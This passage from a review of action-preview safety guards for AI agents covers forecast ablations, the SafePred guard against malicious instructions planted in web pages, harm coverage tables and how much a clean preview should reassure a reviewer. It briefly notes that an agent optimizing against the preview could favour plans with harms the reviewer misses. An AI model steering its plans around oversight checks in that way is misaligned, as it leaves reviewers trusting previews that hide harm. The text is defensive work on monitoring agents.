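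### Corrupted forecasts and a real sandbox

To test whether the content of a forecast matters, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the enforced setting. Four alterations removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, or garbled its key words. Another reversed the whole forecast, so the program blocked actions that the forecaster had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. They also replaced the forecaster with a sandbox that carried out the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules.

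The table gives rule-keeping and task completion on the digital work.

| Feedback on the agent's action | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Result from the sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

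When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen3.5-27B followed the rules slightly better than with normal forecasts (88.6 against 85.1) but completed much less of its work (71.9 against 82.4). GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern, while Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both scores. Zhao and colleagues correctly conclude that safety gains can persist under corrupted predictions, but this is less surprising given that the four alterations to the explanation left the forecaster's verdict on the action intact. The program could still block the same actions, but the agent did not learn why. The drop in completed work suggests that the explanation mainly helps the agent find an acceptable alternative.

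Each model got its best rule-keeping score with the reversed forecast, because an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules. A safety score therefore needs a completion score alongside it. The same applies when a reviewer, whether a program or a person, refuses most plans.

The sandbox is the most informative comparison because it replaces a guess about the action's effect with the real effect. It improved rule-keeping for Gemini-3.7-Flash by 10 points over normal forecasts but made almost no difference for the other two models. So the forecaster's mistakes about single actions were not the main reason violations remained. Zhao and colleagues point out that a sandbox test of one action doesn't stop the agent from making a bad choice later. A sandbox worked much better in the tests by Wu and colleagues, where each dangerous effect came from a single command and showed up as soon as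 the command ran. Previews of single actions work better for such harms than for violations that develop over several steps.

### SafePred's larger gains

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) report much better results with the design Zhao and colleagues used. SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model describes in words how a proposed action will change the screen and affect the rest of the task. It compares these effects with a list of written policies and gives the action a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and tries again. In the paper's motivating example, an agent upgrades a computer's built-in version of Python to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that need the old version break.

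The evaluation used two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm has 100 computer tasks in which the agent may misbehave or come across malicious instructions. WASP has 84 web tasks, all with malicious instructions planted in a page.

| Guard | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
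| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

HarmonyGuard judges the current action without forecasting its effects, so comparing it with SafePred shows how much the forecasts add. On WASP, SafePred follows policy on 82 tasks and HarmonyGuard on 78, so most of the improvement in following policy doesn't require forecasts. Chen and colleagues themselves classify all the risks in WASP as immediate. A planted instruction is already visible on the screen, so a guard can detect it without a forecast.

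Delayed harms are a better test of foresight. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks that carry these risks, such as editing a system file or sending someone a secret key. The unguarded agent followed the policies in 41 of them (93.2%). SafePred had no violations. An agent given only a general safety prompt also had none, but it completed just one task. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecasts from SafePred, compliance fell back to 93%. The evidence that forecasts prevent delayed harm therefore comes from three tasks.

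It is also unclear how many more of these tasks the agent completes with SafePred. The paper reports a 35.0% success rate on the 44 tasks, the same as its rate over all 100, but 35% of 44 is not a whole number. By the paper's other figures, SafePred succeeded on 35 of all 100 tasks and 24 of the 56 outside this group, which implies 11 successes in the 44, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent.

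Differences in the tests probably explain much of the gap between SafePred's results and the weaker ones of Zhao and colleagues. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026 and followed many of the planted instructions, which left more room for improvement. SafePred's largest gains were also on these planted-instruction attacks, whereas Zhao and colleagues studied rules about access and information, whose violations may not be visible on a page.

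Neither study tested whether the forecaster would detect a harm that its policies did not cover. Chen and colleagues extracted SafePred's policies from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so the forecaster had a description of the kinds of harm the benchmarks would score. They also added a general policy against actions that do not serve the user's goal. In one case the forecaster predicted that the agent would type the made-up password "password" at a prompt, and it blocked this under a policy against arbitrary decisions. The agent then proposed waiting for the user to enter the password.

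In their analysis of failures, Chen and colleagues found that SafePred most often failed when it treated a malicious instruction as an ordinary warning. They conclude that the quality of the written policies limits the forecasts. If a policy is vague, SafePred may predict an outcome accurately and still not issue a warning, like the robot that detects a scratch on the wall but has no information that people mind. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely include delayed or cumulative harm.

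### Learned models with a state

Many learned world models fall between the heating simulator and a language model. Their state has a fixed size, but training determines what it contains, and nobody labels its parts. Like the model trained only to predict the heating bill, they may leave out facts that matter for safety.

What a preview leaves out depends on what the model predicts. A model that generates video may produce convincing pictures with the wrong physics, and carbon dioxide would not be visible in them. Some models for self-driving cars predict which parts of the space around the car will be occupied. Wang and colleagues warn that such models may miss rare or hidden objects. These models might also miss a shallow puddle in plain view, because it occupies almost no space.

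*Outcome-Aware Agents* tests learned models in small artificial worlds, where the true effect of every action is known. Each world has 10 or 20 variables, and each variable's next value depends on a few of the others plus some noise. An action sets one variable to a chosen value. One variable measures safety, and an action is unsafe if that variable reaches a threshold within three steps. The safety variable is the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner usually has to trace an action's effect on it through several other variables.

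The planner simulates six candidate actions, discards those it predicts will be unsafe, and takes the remaining one that best serves its goal. If it has discarded them all, it refuses to act. The structured model has a separate small network for each variable and learns which other variables influence each one. Three unstructured models predict all the variables together.

The paper measures safety on a scale where 0 is a planner that simulates with the true equations and 1 is a planner that assumes actions have no effect. In one world, the true-equation planner chose an unsafe action 3.7% of the time and the no-effect planner 37.7% of the time. The planner using the structured model did so 7.6% of the time, which is about 0.11 on this scale. The averages over all worlds are below. Some actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training.

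| Variables in the world | Variables set by the action | Structured model | Best unstructured model | Structured model with learned variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The structured model made smaller errors than the unstructured ones in all 396 comparisons of three-step predictions. Its advantage in safety is less certain. The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 could be due to chance, since the structured model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs, and the results for 20 variables come from only two worlds. Its safety advantage was clearest for unfamiliar actions in the smaller worlds, where it was safer than each competitor in at least 13 of 15 pairs. It still fell well short of the planner with the true equations.

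The last column gives results for the structured model when it had to learn its own variables instead of using the observed ones. Setting variable 3 then changed the third learned variable, which might not correspond to the third real one. In the smaller worlds, the model could still predict the next step fairly well because it had learned to reproduce the effects of familiar actions, but it failed when it had to follow a new action over several steps. When the researcher made the simulated action change the right observed variable, the score for one-variable actions in the smaller worlds fell from 0.68 to 0.34. An engineer who checks only one-step accuracy could therefore approve a model whose previews are nearly useless for choosing safe actions.

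The paper replaces an earlier version that claimed a 36-fold reduction in safety violations, which its author has withdrawn. In every run, the earlier model had learned that no variable influenced any other. It still did well because each action in the test directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so the planner never needed to predict an indirect effect. The unsafe values also lay outside the range used in training. When the author moved them inside that range, the main competitor's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The original test therefore measured how well a model handled unfamiliar values rather than how well it predicted consequences.

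In both versions, the models observe the safety variable, with a little noise, throughout training, and the planner checks its predicted value before every choice. This is like giving the heating simulator a carbon dioxide sensor and a limit of 1,000 ppm, then testing how well it predicts the level. The corrected paper recommends giving a model the variables that its safety conditions refer to, which helps people who already know what those variables are. It lists partially observable worlds as untested.

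### Harms that nobody listed

None of these experiments tests whether language models overcome the blind spots of ordinary simulators. Such a test would leave a harm out of the forecaster's rules and instructions, then score whether the forecaster mentions it anyway. Zhao and colleagues sometimes withheld the specific rules but still gave general guidance about the same kind of danger. SafePred's policies came from the benchmarks' own papers. *Outcome-Aware Agents* used no language models and showed its models the safety variable. Qian and colleagues measured task success rather than harm.

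The experiments also don't show which kinds of harm forecasters tend to miss. Zhao and colleagues combine all risky actions in their recall figures, so a forecaster that catches every leak of personal details and no other violation could have the same score as one that catches half of each kind. A building manager would need separate rates for stale air, dust and a disabled fire alarm. The researchers also did not test whether asking several times, or asking several models, catches harms a single forecast misses.

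Even a better benchmark would probably overestimate recall for new harms. A language model asked today about giving diclofenac to cattle may well mention vultures, because its training data probably includes this famous case. A model trained only on texts from 1993 would have had to infer the danger from what people then knew about the drug and the birds that eat dead cattle, which no drug regulator had done. To measure recall for new harms, researchers would have to plant a harm that appears in no text, or train a model on texts from before a real harm came to light and then ask it about the plan that caused it.

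## Finding out which harms a simulator is blind to

A blind spot is a kind of harm that a preview would not show even if it occurred. A manager could find the blind spots of the meeting room's simulator by reading its single equation and noticing what is missing, but few simulators are that short. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) asks how anyone can know whether a model of the world is adequate for assuring safety. She notes that engineers often use different models, with different assumptions, to analyse hazards, run simulations and monitor systems. Her article does not offer a method, but several exist, and they differ in the resources they require and the harms they miss.

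### The harm coverage table

The simplest method is to make a harm coverage table, which lists kinds of harm and, next to each one, the simulated variable, if any, that would reveal it. The engineer should list the harms first, using sources independent of the simulator, such as accident records, complaints, published classifications of harm, and the people the plans affect. An engineer who starts instead from the simulator's outputs, indoor temperature and heating power, will think only of cold and cost, and the table will have no empty rows to show what the simulator misses.

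For the meeting room, the manager could talk to the people who use it, the maintenance staff, a ventilation engineer and the people next door.

| Harm | Who might raise it | Variable that would reveal it | Does the simulator have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Occupants | Temperature at each seat | Only the room's average |
| Cost | Building's owner | Heating power, fan power, price of equipment | Only heating power |
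| Stale air | Ventilation engineer | Carbon dioxide, or outdoor air per person | No |
| Damp | Maintenance staff | Water in the air and temperature of the coldest surface | No |
| Noise | Occupants | Sound level at the seats | No |
| Effects on neighbouring rooms | People next door | Heat flow through the shared wall | No |

The simulator covers two rows in part and four not at all. Some of those four matter for plans that looked harmless. Plan A keeps the air fresh, but its added heat exchanger is an extra obstacle for the fan to push air through, so the room may become noisier. Lowering the thermostat to 19 °C draws heat from the room next door. If the shared wall passes 50 W/K and the neighbours keep their room at 21 °C, they lose 100 W to the meeting room, and their heater has to replace it.

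Predicting damp takes two variables, the moisture in the indoor air and the temperature of the coldest surface. Suppose each of the 20 people gives off 50 g of water an hour and the outdoor air carries 4 g per cubic metre. The indoor air then carries about 5.4 g per cubic metre with the fan at plan A's 200 L/s, and about 7.5 g at plan B's 80 L/s. Air at 5 °C can hold only 6.8 g per cubic metre, so if the coldest window pane is at 5 °C, water will run down it under plan B but not under plan A.

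When a row is empty, the manager should check that harm in some other way whenever a plan could cause it. For stale air, the manager can require every plan to state the airflow per person. For noise, someone can switch on the new equipment and listen. The manager can ignore the stale-air row for a plan that changes only the thermostat, since that can't make the air stale.

A filled row can mislead if the entry is true only under some conditions. In a building without heat exchangers, an engineer could reasonably enter "heating power" in the row for stale air, because a formula links the two. The entry becomes false when the agent proposes a heat exchanger. Each entry should state the conditions under which the variable reveals the harm, and someone has to revisit the table when the agent gains new controls.

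The table for one room takes only a few conversations to make, and the manager can reuse it for every plan. It reveals harms that someone outside the simulator team knows about, but it misses any harm that none of its sources has thought of. It also doesn't test whether the simulator accurately predicts the variables it represents.

### Asking experts to rank phenomena

The nuclear industry has a more formal procedure, the Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the exercises it sponsors in *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*. Each starts with a clearly defined technical issue, and a contractor often reviews what is already known. The NRC then convenes experts from around the world, who brainstorm phenomena that might arise and rank each by how much is known about it and how much it matters for safety. *A Phenomena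 Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise* (Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues, 2008) reports on a panel of seven fire scientists who did this for the modelling of fires in nuclear power plants.

A PIRT can identify omitted effects, because the experts start from the physical situation and could list a phenomenon that no existing program represents. But they rank its importance only for the issue they were given. A panel on the meeting room might produce the following table, with one column of rankings for each of two issues.

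| Phenomenon | Importance for heating energy | Importance for health | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat loss through the walls | High | Low | Good |
| People opening windows | High | Medium | Poor |
| Build-up of exhaled air | Low | High | Good |
| Dust when air bypasses the filter | None | Medium | Poor |

If the building's owner asks only about heating energy, the panel will rank exhaled air near the bottom, and the engineer will have good reason to leave it out of the simulator. The panel therefore has to consider health as well. Phenomena that the panel ranks as important but poorly understood, such as people opening windows, are the ones to investigate first.

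PIRT rankings record opinions. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) describes them as perceived importance and perceived understanding, and calls the approach "rough-and-ready". It recommends PIRT for choosing which validation experiments to fund when money is limited. This can lead to the wrong choice when a phenomenon's importance is not yet apparent. In the early 1980s, a panel would probably have ranked the steep fall in nitrogen dioxide towards the poles as poorly understood but unimportant for the ozone layer, and might well have chosen other experiments.

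The NRC has sponsored three exercises on new kinds of reactor fuel. The first took place in April 2019 and led to a final report two months later. The second ran from September 2020 to April 2021, and the third from October 2023 to March 2024, with a report in May. Spending months on a panel is practical for a simulator that will support many decisions, but nobody can convene one each time an agent proposes a plan. The NRC credits the first exercise with a large part in its interim guidance on one type of fuel coating, which is evidence that the ranking was useful but doesn't show how many phenomena the panel missed.

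### What credibility standards ask

Credibility standards set out how much evidence engineers should gather before anyone relies on a simulator. One of the best known is V&V 40, which the engineering society ASME wrote for medical devices. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* describes its steps. The engineer states the question that the simulator will help to answer, then the simulator's role in answering it, which the standard calls the context of use. The engineer then assesses model risk, which *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains as a combination of how much the decision relies on the simulator compared with other evidence and how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the testing has to be.

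*Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan* applies V&V 40 to a simulation of blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump. The engineers judged the simulator's influence low and the consequence of a wrong decision high, which gave a risk of 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. They therefore aimed for at least medium rigour on most of the standard's 13 credibility factors, which include software quality, numerical error, the form of the model, its inputs, the test conditions, and the relevance of the quantities of interest.

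None of the 13 is specifically about omitted effects. An assessor could raise them under the form of the model or the relevance of the quantities of interest, but whether this happens depends on how the engineer words the question. If the question for the meeting room is "How much heat would a slower fan save?", heating power is the right quantity, and the simulator may pass. If the question is "Should we slow the fan?", an assessor can object that heating power answers only part of it. The step on wrong decisions also gives the engineer a chance to consider harms that the simulator leaves out. However, its result only determines how strictly to test the simulator, and a stricter test of the heating forecast reveals nothing about the room's air.

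This is consistent with V&V 40's purpose. *In silico trials* defines credibility under the standard as trust in a model's predictive capability for a specific context of use, and a heating simulator can deserve that trust. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) also bases its advice to device makers on risk. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a questionnaire from the French research institute IRT SystemX that scores a simulator in five areas: robustness and sensitivity, uncertainty and margin, verification, validation, and use. Omitted effects have no area of their own, though individual questions may touch on them.

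NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) comes closer. NASA first developed it after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, partly in response to the accident investigation's findings. One of its 43 requirements is to record the simulator's assumptions and abstractions, with the reasons for each and its consequences for the intended use. NASA's definition of abstraction includes leaving out aspects of the real system. An engineer who knowingly left air quality out of the room's simulator would have to record the omission and its consequences, but one who never thought about air quality would have nothing to record.

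NASA also advises engineers to record "significant physical processes, effects, scenarios, or environments not considered" in the uncertainty assessment. This is the plainest request for a record of omitted effects in any of these standards. It appears twice, once for developing a simulator and once for using it, but only as a recommendation. Another recommendation, though, is to limit the simulator to interactions relevant to its intended use, to reduce risk to the project. This is sensible, since nobody can model everything, but it means a simulator intended for energy forecasts will deliberately leave out the air.

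The most useful requirement for a reviewer applies when someone wants to use the simulator for a new purpose. NASA requires a comparison between the proposed use and the simulator's approved uses. If the new use falls outside these, or outside the conditions in which engineers validated the simulator, the results must carry a warning that states which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results.

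If the engineers validated the room's simulator with the fan at 200 L/s and Plan B runs the fan at 80 L/s, the plan's preview would need a warning even if nobody had ever mentioned carbon dioxide. The warning wouldn't identify the harm, but it would give the manager a reason to look for one. A program can check every plan this way with very little computation, because it only has to compare the plan's inputs with the validated ranges. The check fails when a plan changes something that isn't an input. For example, an agent that opens a bypass around the air filter doesn't change the thermostat setting or the airflow, so every input stays within its range and no warning appears. NASA (2026) has added an appendix on use statements to a handbook on applying the standard.

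### Effects that components declare

One can ask the maker of each component what that component affects, instead of asking an expert what a whole plan might do. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines, already provides a working example. Before it stores a change, it can call outside programs called admission webhooks, which may approve, reject or alter the change. Kubernetes also offers a dry run, which processes a proposed change without storing it. But if a webhook does something else when called, such as updating a separate database, the dry run would have real effects.

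Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* documentation for version 1.35 requires each webhook to declare its side effects in its configuration. "None" means that it has none, and "NoneOnDryRun" means that it may have some but will suppress them during a dry run. If a webhook declares neither, Kubernetes does not send it the dry-run request, and the whole request fails. The user then gets no preview, which is safer than a preview that quietly changes something.

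The declaration exists to keep the dry run safe, but it also helps to find blind spots. A webhook marked "NoneOnDryRun" may have effects when the change goes ahead that the dry run leaves out. The mark doesn't describe these effects, so a reviewer can list the marked webhooks that apply to the proposed change and ask the people responsible what each one does.

The same idea would work for the meeting room if manufacturers declared more than the presence of side effects. Let D be the set of things that a plan's components declare they can change, and S the set of variables that the simulator tracks. The blind spots that the declarations expose are the members of D that are missing from S:

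D \ S

The fan's maker might declare effects on airflow, air quality, heat, noise and electricity use, and the maker of the filter bypass might declare an effect on dust. When the agent proposes to slow the fan, a program can print "air quality, noise: not simulated" beside the preview. The program needs no information about buildings, and the makers write each declaration only once.

Declarations are limited by what their writers know and report. Kubernetes relies on the webhook's configuration, so a webhook that is declared free of side effects but sends an email will also send it during the dry run. A maker may also not know about an effect, as with diclofenac and the vultures. Declarations can also miss harms that come from combining products. Neither the maker of the fan nor the maker of the sealed windows would declare that the occupants may run short of fresh air, because each product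 is harmless with a suitable version of the other.

A supplier can also state what its preview does not check. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this for CloudFormation, which sets up servers, storage and other cloud resources from a template. Before running an update, a user can request a change set, which lists the resources the update would add, modify or delete. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set does not guarantee a successful update, because some failures depend on conditions that arise only while the update is running.

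AWS's *Validate stack deployments* describes six checks that CloudFormation runs on a change set. The checks for template syntax errors and conflicting names can block the update, while the other four only produce warnings. One of those four looks for files in a storage bucket that the update would delete, but does not check the bucket's policies or other settings that could prevent the deletion. The document also lists well over 100 types of resource for which CloudFormation runs no such checks, including DNS records, which direct internet users to the right server, and custom resources, whose behaviour customers program themselves. Users can switch the checks off.

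A reviewer can copy these limits straight into a harm coverage table, so this kind of documentation is more useful than a general disclaimer. But all six checks predict whether the update will fail, and an update can succeed technically and still send a shop's customers to the wrong server. The change set would list the altered DNS record with its old and new values, but the reviewer would have to know which server was right.

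### Planted harms

The methods above produce claims about what a preview would show. An evaluator can test these claims by preparing plans with known bad results, running the simulator on them, mixing their previews with those of harmless plans, and recording what share of the harmful plans the reviewer flags for each kind of harm. This measures the recall of the simulator, screen, and reviewer together.

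*Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes a test like this for a system in which AI agents set up physics simulations and automatic checks look for errors. In the first part, the researchers gave the checks correct values and then introduced 15 errors, one at a time. The correct values raised no alarm, which matters because a check that always raises an alarm would also catch every error.

In the second part, the researchers put seven defects, again one at a time, into a valid simulation of a fluid-filled porous solid. They switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation to learn what the simulation itself and the later checks on its output would catch. One defect was a physically impossible negative density for the solid. The later checks examine the fluid's density, because that is the one the simulation saves, so this error has to be caught before the simulation runs.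 Someone filling in a harm coverage table could easily confuse two such quantities, writing "density" beside a harm that depends on a density the simulation doesn't save. The researchers planted faulty inputs rather than harmful plans, but the same method applies to both.

In the meeting room example, suppose the manager prepares ten plans that would each leave somebody cold. Six chill the whole room, and four chill only the seats beside the leaky window. The simulator predicts the average temperature, so the manager flags the first six and misses the other four. Recall is 60% for cold, even though the table lists "temperature" in that row, and zero for stale air.

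The 60% figure depends on the mixture of plans. With nine whole-room plans and one window-seat plan, it would have been 90%. It would fall once the agent used the simulator to search for plans. If the manager refuses any preview below 19 °C, the search discards plans that chill the whole room and keeps those that chill only the window seats, so the agent's proposals may contain only the kind of harm the manager misses. It is safer to plant plans produced by a planner under the same limits as in real use.

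The number of plans needed depends on the simulator. If it uses fixed equations, one matched pair may be enough to prove a blind spot. Plans A and B had the same preview but different air quality, so more such pairs would add nothing. If the preview varies from run to run, as a language model's forecast does, the manager needs many plans of each kind. Even if the reviewer flags all 20 planted cases of stale air, the true recall could be as low as about 86%, because a reviewer with that recall would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

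This method is cheaper and safer than a trial because nobody has to carry out the harmful plans. Someone needs to know what each plan would do, either from past experience or from calculations outside the simulator. The main limit is that people can only plant harms they know about. A manager can reduce this problem slightly by asking someone who did not build the simulator and has not read the harm coverage table to choose what to plant.

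### Replaying past incidents

Real accidents contain harms that nobody would have thought to plant. In an incident replay, the manager reconstructs a past plan that went wrong, as it stood before anyone knew the result, and runs the simulator on it. The replay tests whether a reviewer who saw that preview would have refused the plan.

Suppose the building's log contains 40 complaints that followed changes to the heating or ventilation: 18 about cold, 12 about stuffiness, five about noise, three about damp and two from the neighbours. The manager replays the 40 changes and finds that the preview would have warned of 11 of the complaints (28%), all of them about cold. Unlike planted harms, the log also gives the manager an idea of how often each kind of harm occurs. Stuffiness is the most common complaint that the preview missed entirely, so an engineer who can add only one variable should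 add carbon dioxide.

The replay is a fair test only if the simulator's builders did not learn from the same incidents. If an engineer adds the carbon dioxide equation after a complaint about stuffy air, the simulator will predict the stuffy air when the manager replays that incident. This shows that the repair works, but not whether other gaps remain. The manager can avoid the problem by testing the simulator as it was on a chosen date against later incidents. The same rule applies to a language model, because its training data may describe the incidents.

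Hindsight can also distort the result. A manager who knows that a plan ended in a damp wall will look for signs of damp in the preview. It is better to give the previews to someone who doesn't know the outcomes, mixed with previews of changes that caused no complaints, and to count the false alarms as well.

Most of the effort goes into the records. A log may contain "room freezing, Tuesday" but not the state of the thermostat, the fan or the weather, which leaves no plan to replay. Organisations that use AI agents are better placed because they can store every proposed plan with its preview and the reviewer's decision. If something goes wrong months later, they can look up what the reviewer saw.

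Incident records are a biased sample of what has happened. People notice harms that interrupt their work, but they may never record slow and distant ones. An incident record from 1995 would have contained nothing about the vultures. Records also cover only plans that somebody has tried, and people often use an AI planner because it may propose something new.

### Comparing previews with measurements

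After a plan goes ahead, an engineer can compare the preview with what happened. This is the most familiar test of a simulator, and it can reveal an omitted variable that nobody had listed, provided the variable has a large enough effect on something the engineer measures.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents that run experiments can draw the right conclusion from such a comparison. In one group of tasks, the agent has a heat-flow simulator that lacks some real physics, such as radiation, heat lost through the sides, or a conductivity that changes with temperature. The agent should notice that the simulator is inadequate and widen its uncertainty. In another group, the agent receives several candidate simulators and has to recognise when none of them fits. Some tasks combine missing physics with a program that solves its equations too coarsely, and there the agent should fix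 the numerical error before attributing the mismatch to the physics. About 30% of the tasks are controls, which test whether an agent reports a problem when there is none.

The researchers grade how serious the missing physics is by fitting the simulator to the noise-free truth as well as possible and dividing the remaining error by the measurement noise. The tasks score around 2, 5 and 15. This scale suits a test of what data can reveal, but the method cannot register missing variables that leave the data unchanged. In the meeting room with sealed windows, the missing carbon dioxide would score zero because it does not affect the heating.

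Even the open window might score close to zero, although its extra heat is nearly three times the meter's day-to-day variation. The scale uses the error left after fitting, and raising the walls' heat loss in the simulator hides the window's effect on working days. Comparing previews with measurements therefore works best before anyone recalibrates the simulator, and on days that differ as much as possible.

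Engineers should also investigate errors that make the result look better than the preview. When the thermostat goes down to 19 °C and the room next door supplies 100 W through the wall, the meeting room's heater uses 4.02 kW instead of the 4.12 kW in the preview. The manager is unlikely to ask why the savings are larger than the agent promised, but the neighbours are paying for the extra 100 W.

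An engineer can check for harms the simulator doesn't cover by taking measurements for the empty rows of the harm coverage table. A carbon dioxide sensor, for example, is useful even without a prediction, because the engineer can compare readings from before and after the change. Occupants can also notice problems that no sensor was installed to measure. If the manager slows the fan for one afternoon and asks them whether anything is different, they may mention a smell, a draught or a rattle that nobody had put on a list.

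A trial requires someone to carry out the plan. That is acceptable when the risk is an afternoon of stale air in one room, but not when the plan has irreversible effects. A short trial also misses harms that take longer to appear or that fall on people outside the room.

### The list of harms has gaps too

Almost all of these methods depend on a list. The harm coverage table lists harms, a PIRT lists phenomena, planted harms are a list of bad plans, and engineers use a list to decide what to measure. Any such list is a simplified model of what can go wrong, and like the simulator, it may leave out a variable. Checking it for omissions takes a second list, which may have omissions of its own, and no method described here ends this regress. A full harm coverage table shows that the simulator covers the listed harms, but the share of all harms they represent remains unknown.

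The simulator and the lists of harms can have different gaps. The simulator left out carbon dioxide because its builders cared about heat, but the ventilation engineer did not have that reason to leave it out. If three people each have a 30% chance of missing a given harm, and their omissions are independent, there is only a 2.7% chance that all three will miss it. If they all copy the same checklist, the chance stays at 30%.

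It is unrealistic to expect people's omissions to be fully independent, because some harms are hard for everyone to think of. Suppose that 90% of harms are fairly obvious and each person misses 10% of them, while the other 10% are obscure and each person misses 95% of them. One person's list then leaves out 18.5% of all harms. Three lists together would leave out about 0.6% if the omissions were independent, but here they leave out 8.7%. Nearly all of these are obscure harms, because three lists catch almost all the obvious ones, and adding more lists would reduce the remaining omissions only slowly.

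Lists of possible harms are therefore more useful when they come from different kinds of sources. Three ventilation engineers are likely to miss the same things, whereas an accident record, manufacturers' declarations and a conversation with the cleaners draw on different information. The record contains harms that have happened, whether or not anyone understood them. The declarations can include dust from the filter bypass before anyone has opened it. The cleaners may know that the windowsill is already damp in January. The overlap between such lists also gives a rough estimate of how many harms are missing from all of them.

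Language models make it easy to produce more lists of harms, but the lists may not be independent. If one model proposes the plan, forecasts its effects and lists the harms, a harm it tends to overlook may be missing from all three. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the value of using a learned world model as an evaluator depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system under test, and whether the simulated conditions cover those in which the system will operate. They add that components that share representations and training data can fail together. Asking a second model from another developer helps only to the extent that the two models learned from different material.

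People can add a row for a kind of harm to a harm coverage table without knowing that the harm will occur. The table could therefore have helped even with the vultures, which look like the hardest case for this reply because nobody in 1993 knew that diclofenac was poisonous to them. Anyone who had seen vultures eat a dead cow in an Indian field could have suggested a row for animals that feed on carcasses. The regulators' tests on cattle would have left that row empty, which might have prompted somebody to ask for a test on birds.

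## How much a clean preview should reassure a reviewer

A harm coverage table lists the harms a preview would miss, but not how likely they are. This matters most when the preview shows nothing wrong, because the manager then has to decide how far to trust it.

### The chance of harm behind a clean preview

Suppose that 3% of an agent's plans would do harm of a kind that the simulator represents, and another 2% would do harm of a kind that it doesn't. The simulator catches 90% of the represented harms and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 plans, the simulator flags 27 of the 30 that would do represented harm, and the other 973 previews are clean. Those 973 plans include the 3 that would do represented harm but were missed and all 20 that would do unrepresented harm, so a clean preview lowers the chance of harm from 5% to 23/973, or about 2.4%.

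In general,

P(harm | clean preview) = ((1 − r)·p + u) / (1 − r·p)

where p is the chance of represented harm, u is the chance of unrepresented harm, and r is the share of represented harms that the simulator catches.

The weight of this evidence depends on how often harmful and harmless plans get clean previews. All 950 harmless plans do, as do 23 (46%) of the 50 harmful ones. A clean preview therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 0.46, from 5:95 to 2.3:95. If the manager approves 50 plans with clean previews, and their chances of harm are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one is harmful.

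If the engineers improve the simulator until it catches every represented harm, the 20 plans with unrepresented harm will still get clean previews. The chance that a plan with a clean preview is harmful is then 20/970, or 2.1%, and further work on the heating equation cannot lower it.

Suppose instead that half of the unrepresented harm comes from stale air, and an engineer adds a crude carbon dioxide equation that catches half of those cases. The chance of harm falls to 1.9%, which is lower than perfect fidelity achieved. If the equation catches 90% of those cases, the chance falls to 1.5%.

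### When better fidelity helps more

The comparison changes if the simulator represents nearly every kind of harm. The table keeps the total at 5% and varies the split. The last three columns give the chance of harm after a clean preview.

| Represented / unrepresented harm | Simulator catches 90% of represented harm | Simulator catches all represented harm | Simulator represents every kind and catches 90% |
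|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% / 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 4.0% / 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 4.5% / 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4.8% / 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

A simulator with perfect fidelity would still miss all the unrepresented harm, while one with full coverage but its current fidelity would miss a tenth of all harm. Perfecting fidelity therefore helps more than completing coverage when the unrepresented share of harm is smaller than the simulator's miss rate. In the first row the unrepresented share is 40% and the miss rate is 10%, so completing coverage helps much more.

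Improving fidelity also reduces risk more than covering more kinds of harm when the simulator catches few of the harms it represents, as a language model with weak recall might. With the split in the first row and a catch rate of 30%, the chance of harm after a clean preview is 4.1%. Perfect fidelity would lower it to 2.1%, while extending the 30% catch rate to every kind of harm would lower it only to 3.6%.

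These figures hold only if the agent did not use the simulator to choose its plans. If it ran the same simulator first and dropped the 27 plans with warnings, the manager would receive 973 plans, all with clean previews, and 2.4% of them would be harmful. A clean preview would then be no evidence of safety, because every plan would have one. If the agent's search also raised the share of plans with unrepresented harm from 2% to 10%, as a search that favours slow fans might, the chance of harm would be 11%.

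### Kinds of harm that have not happened yet

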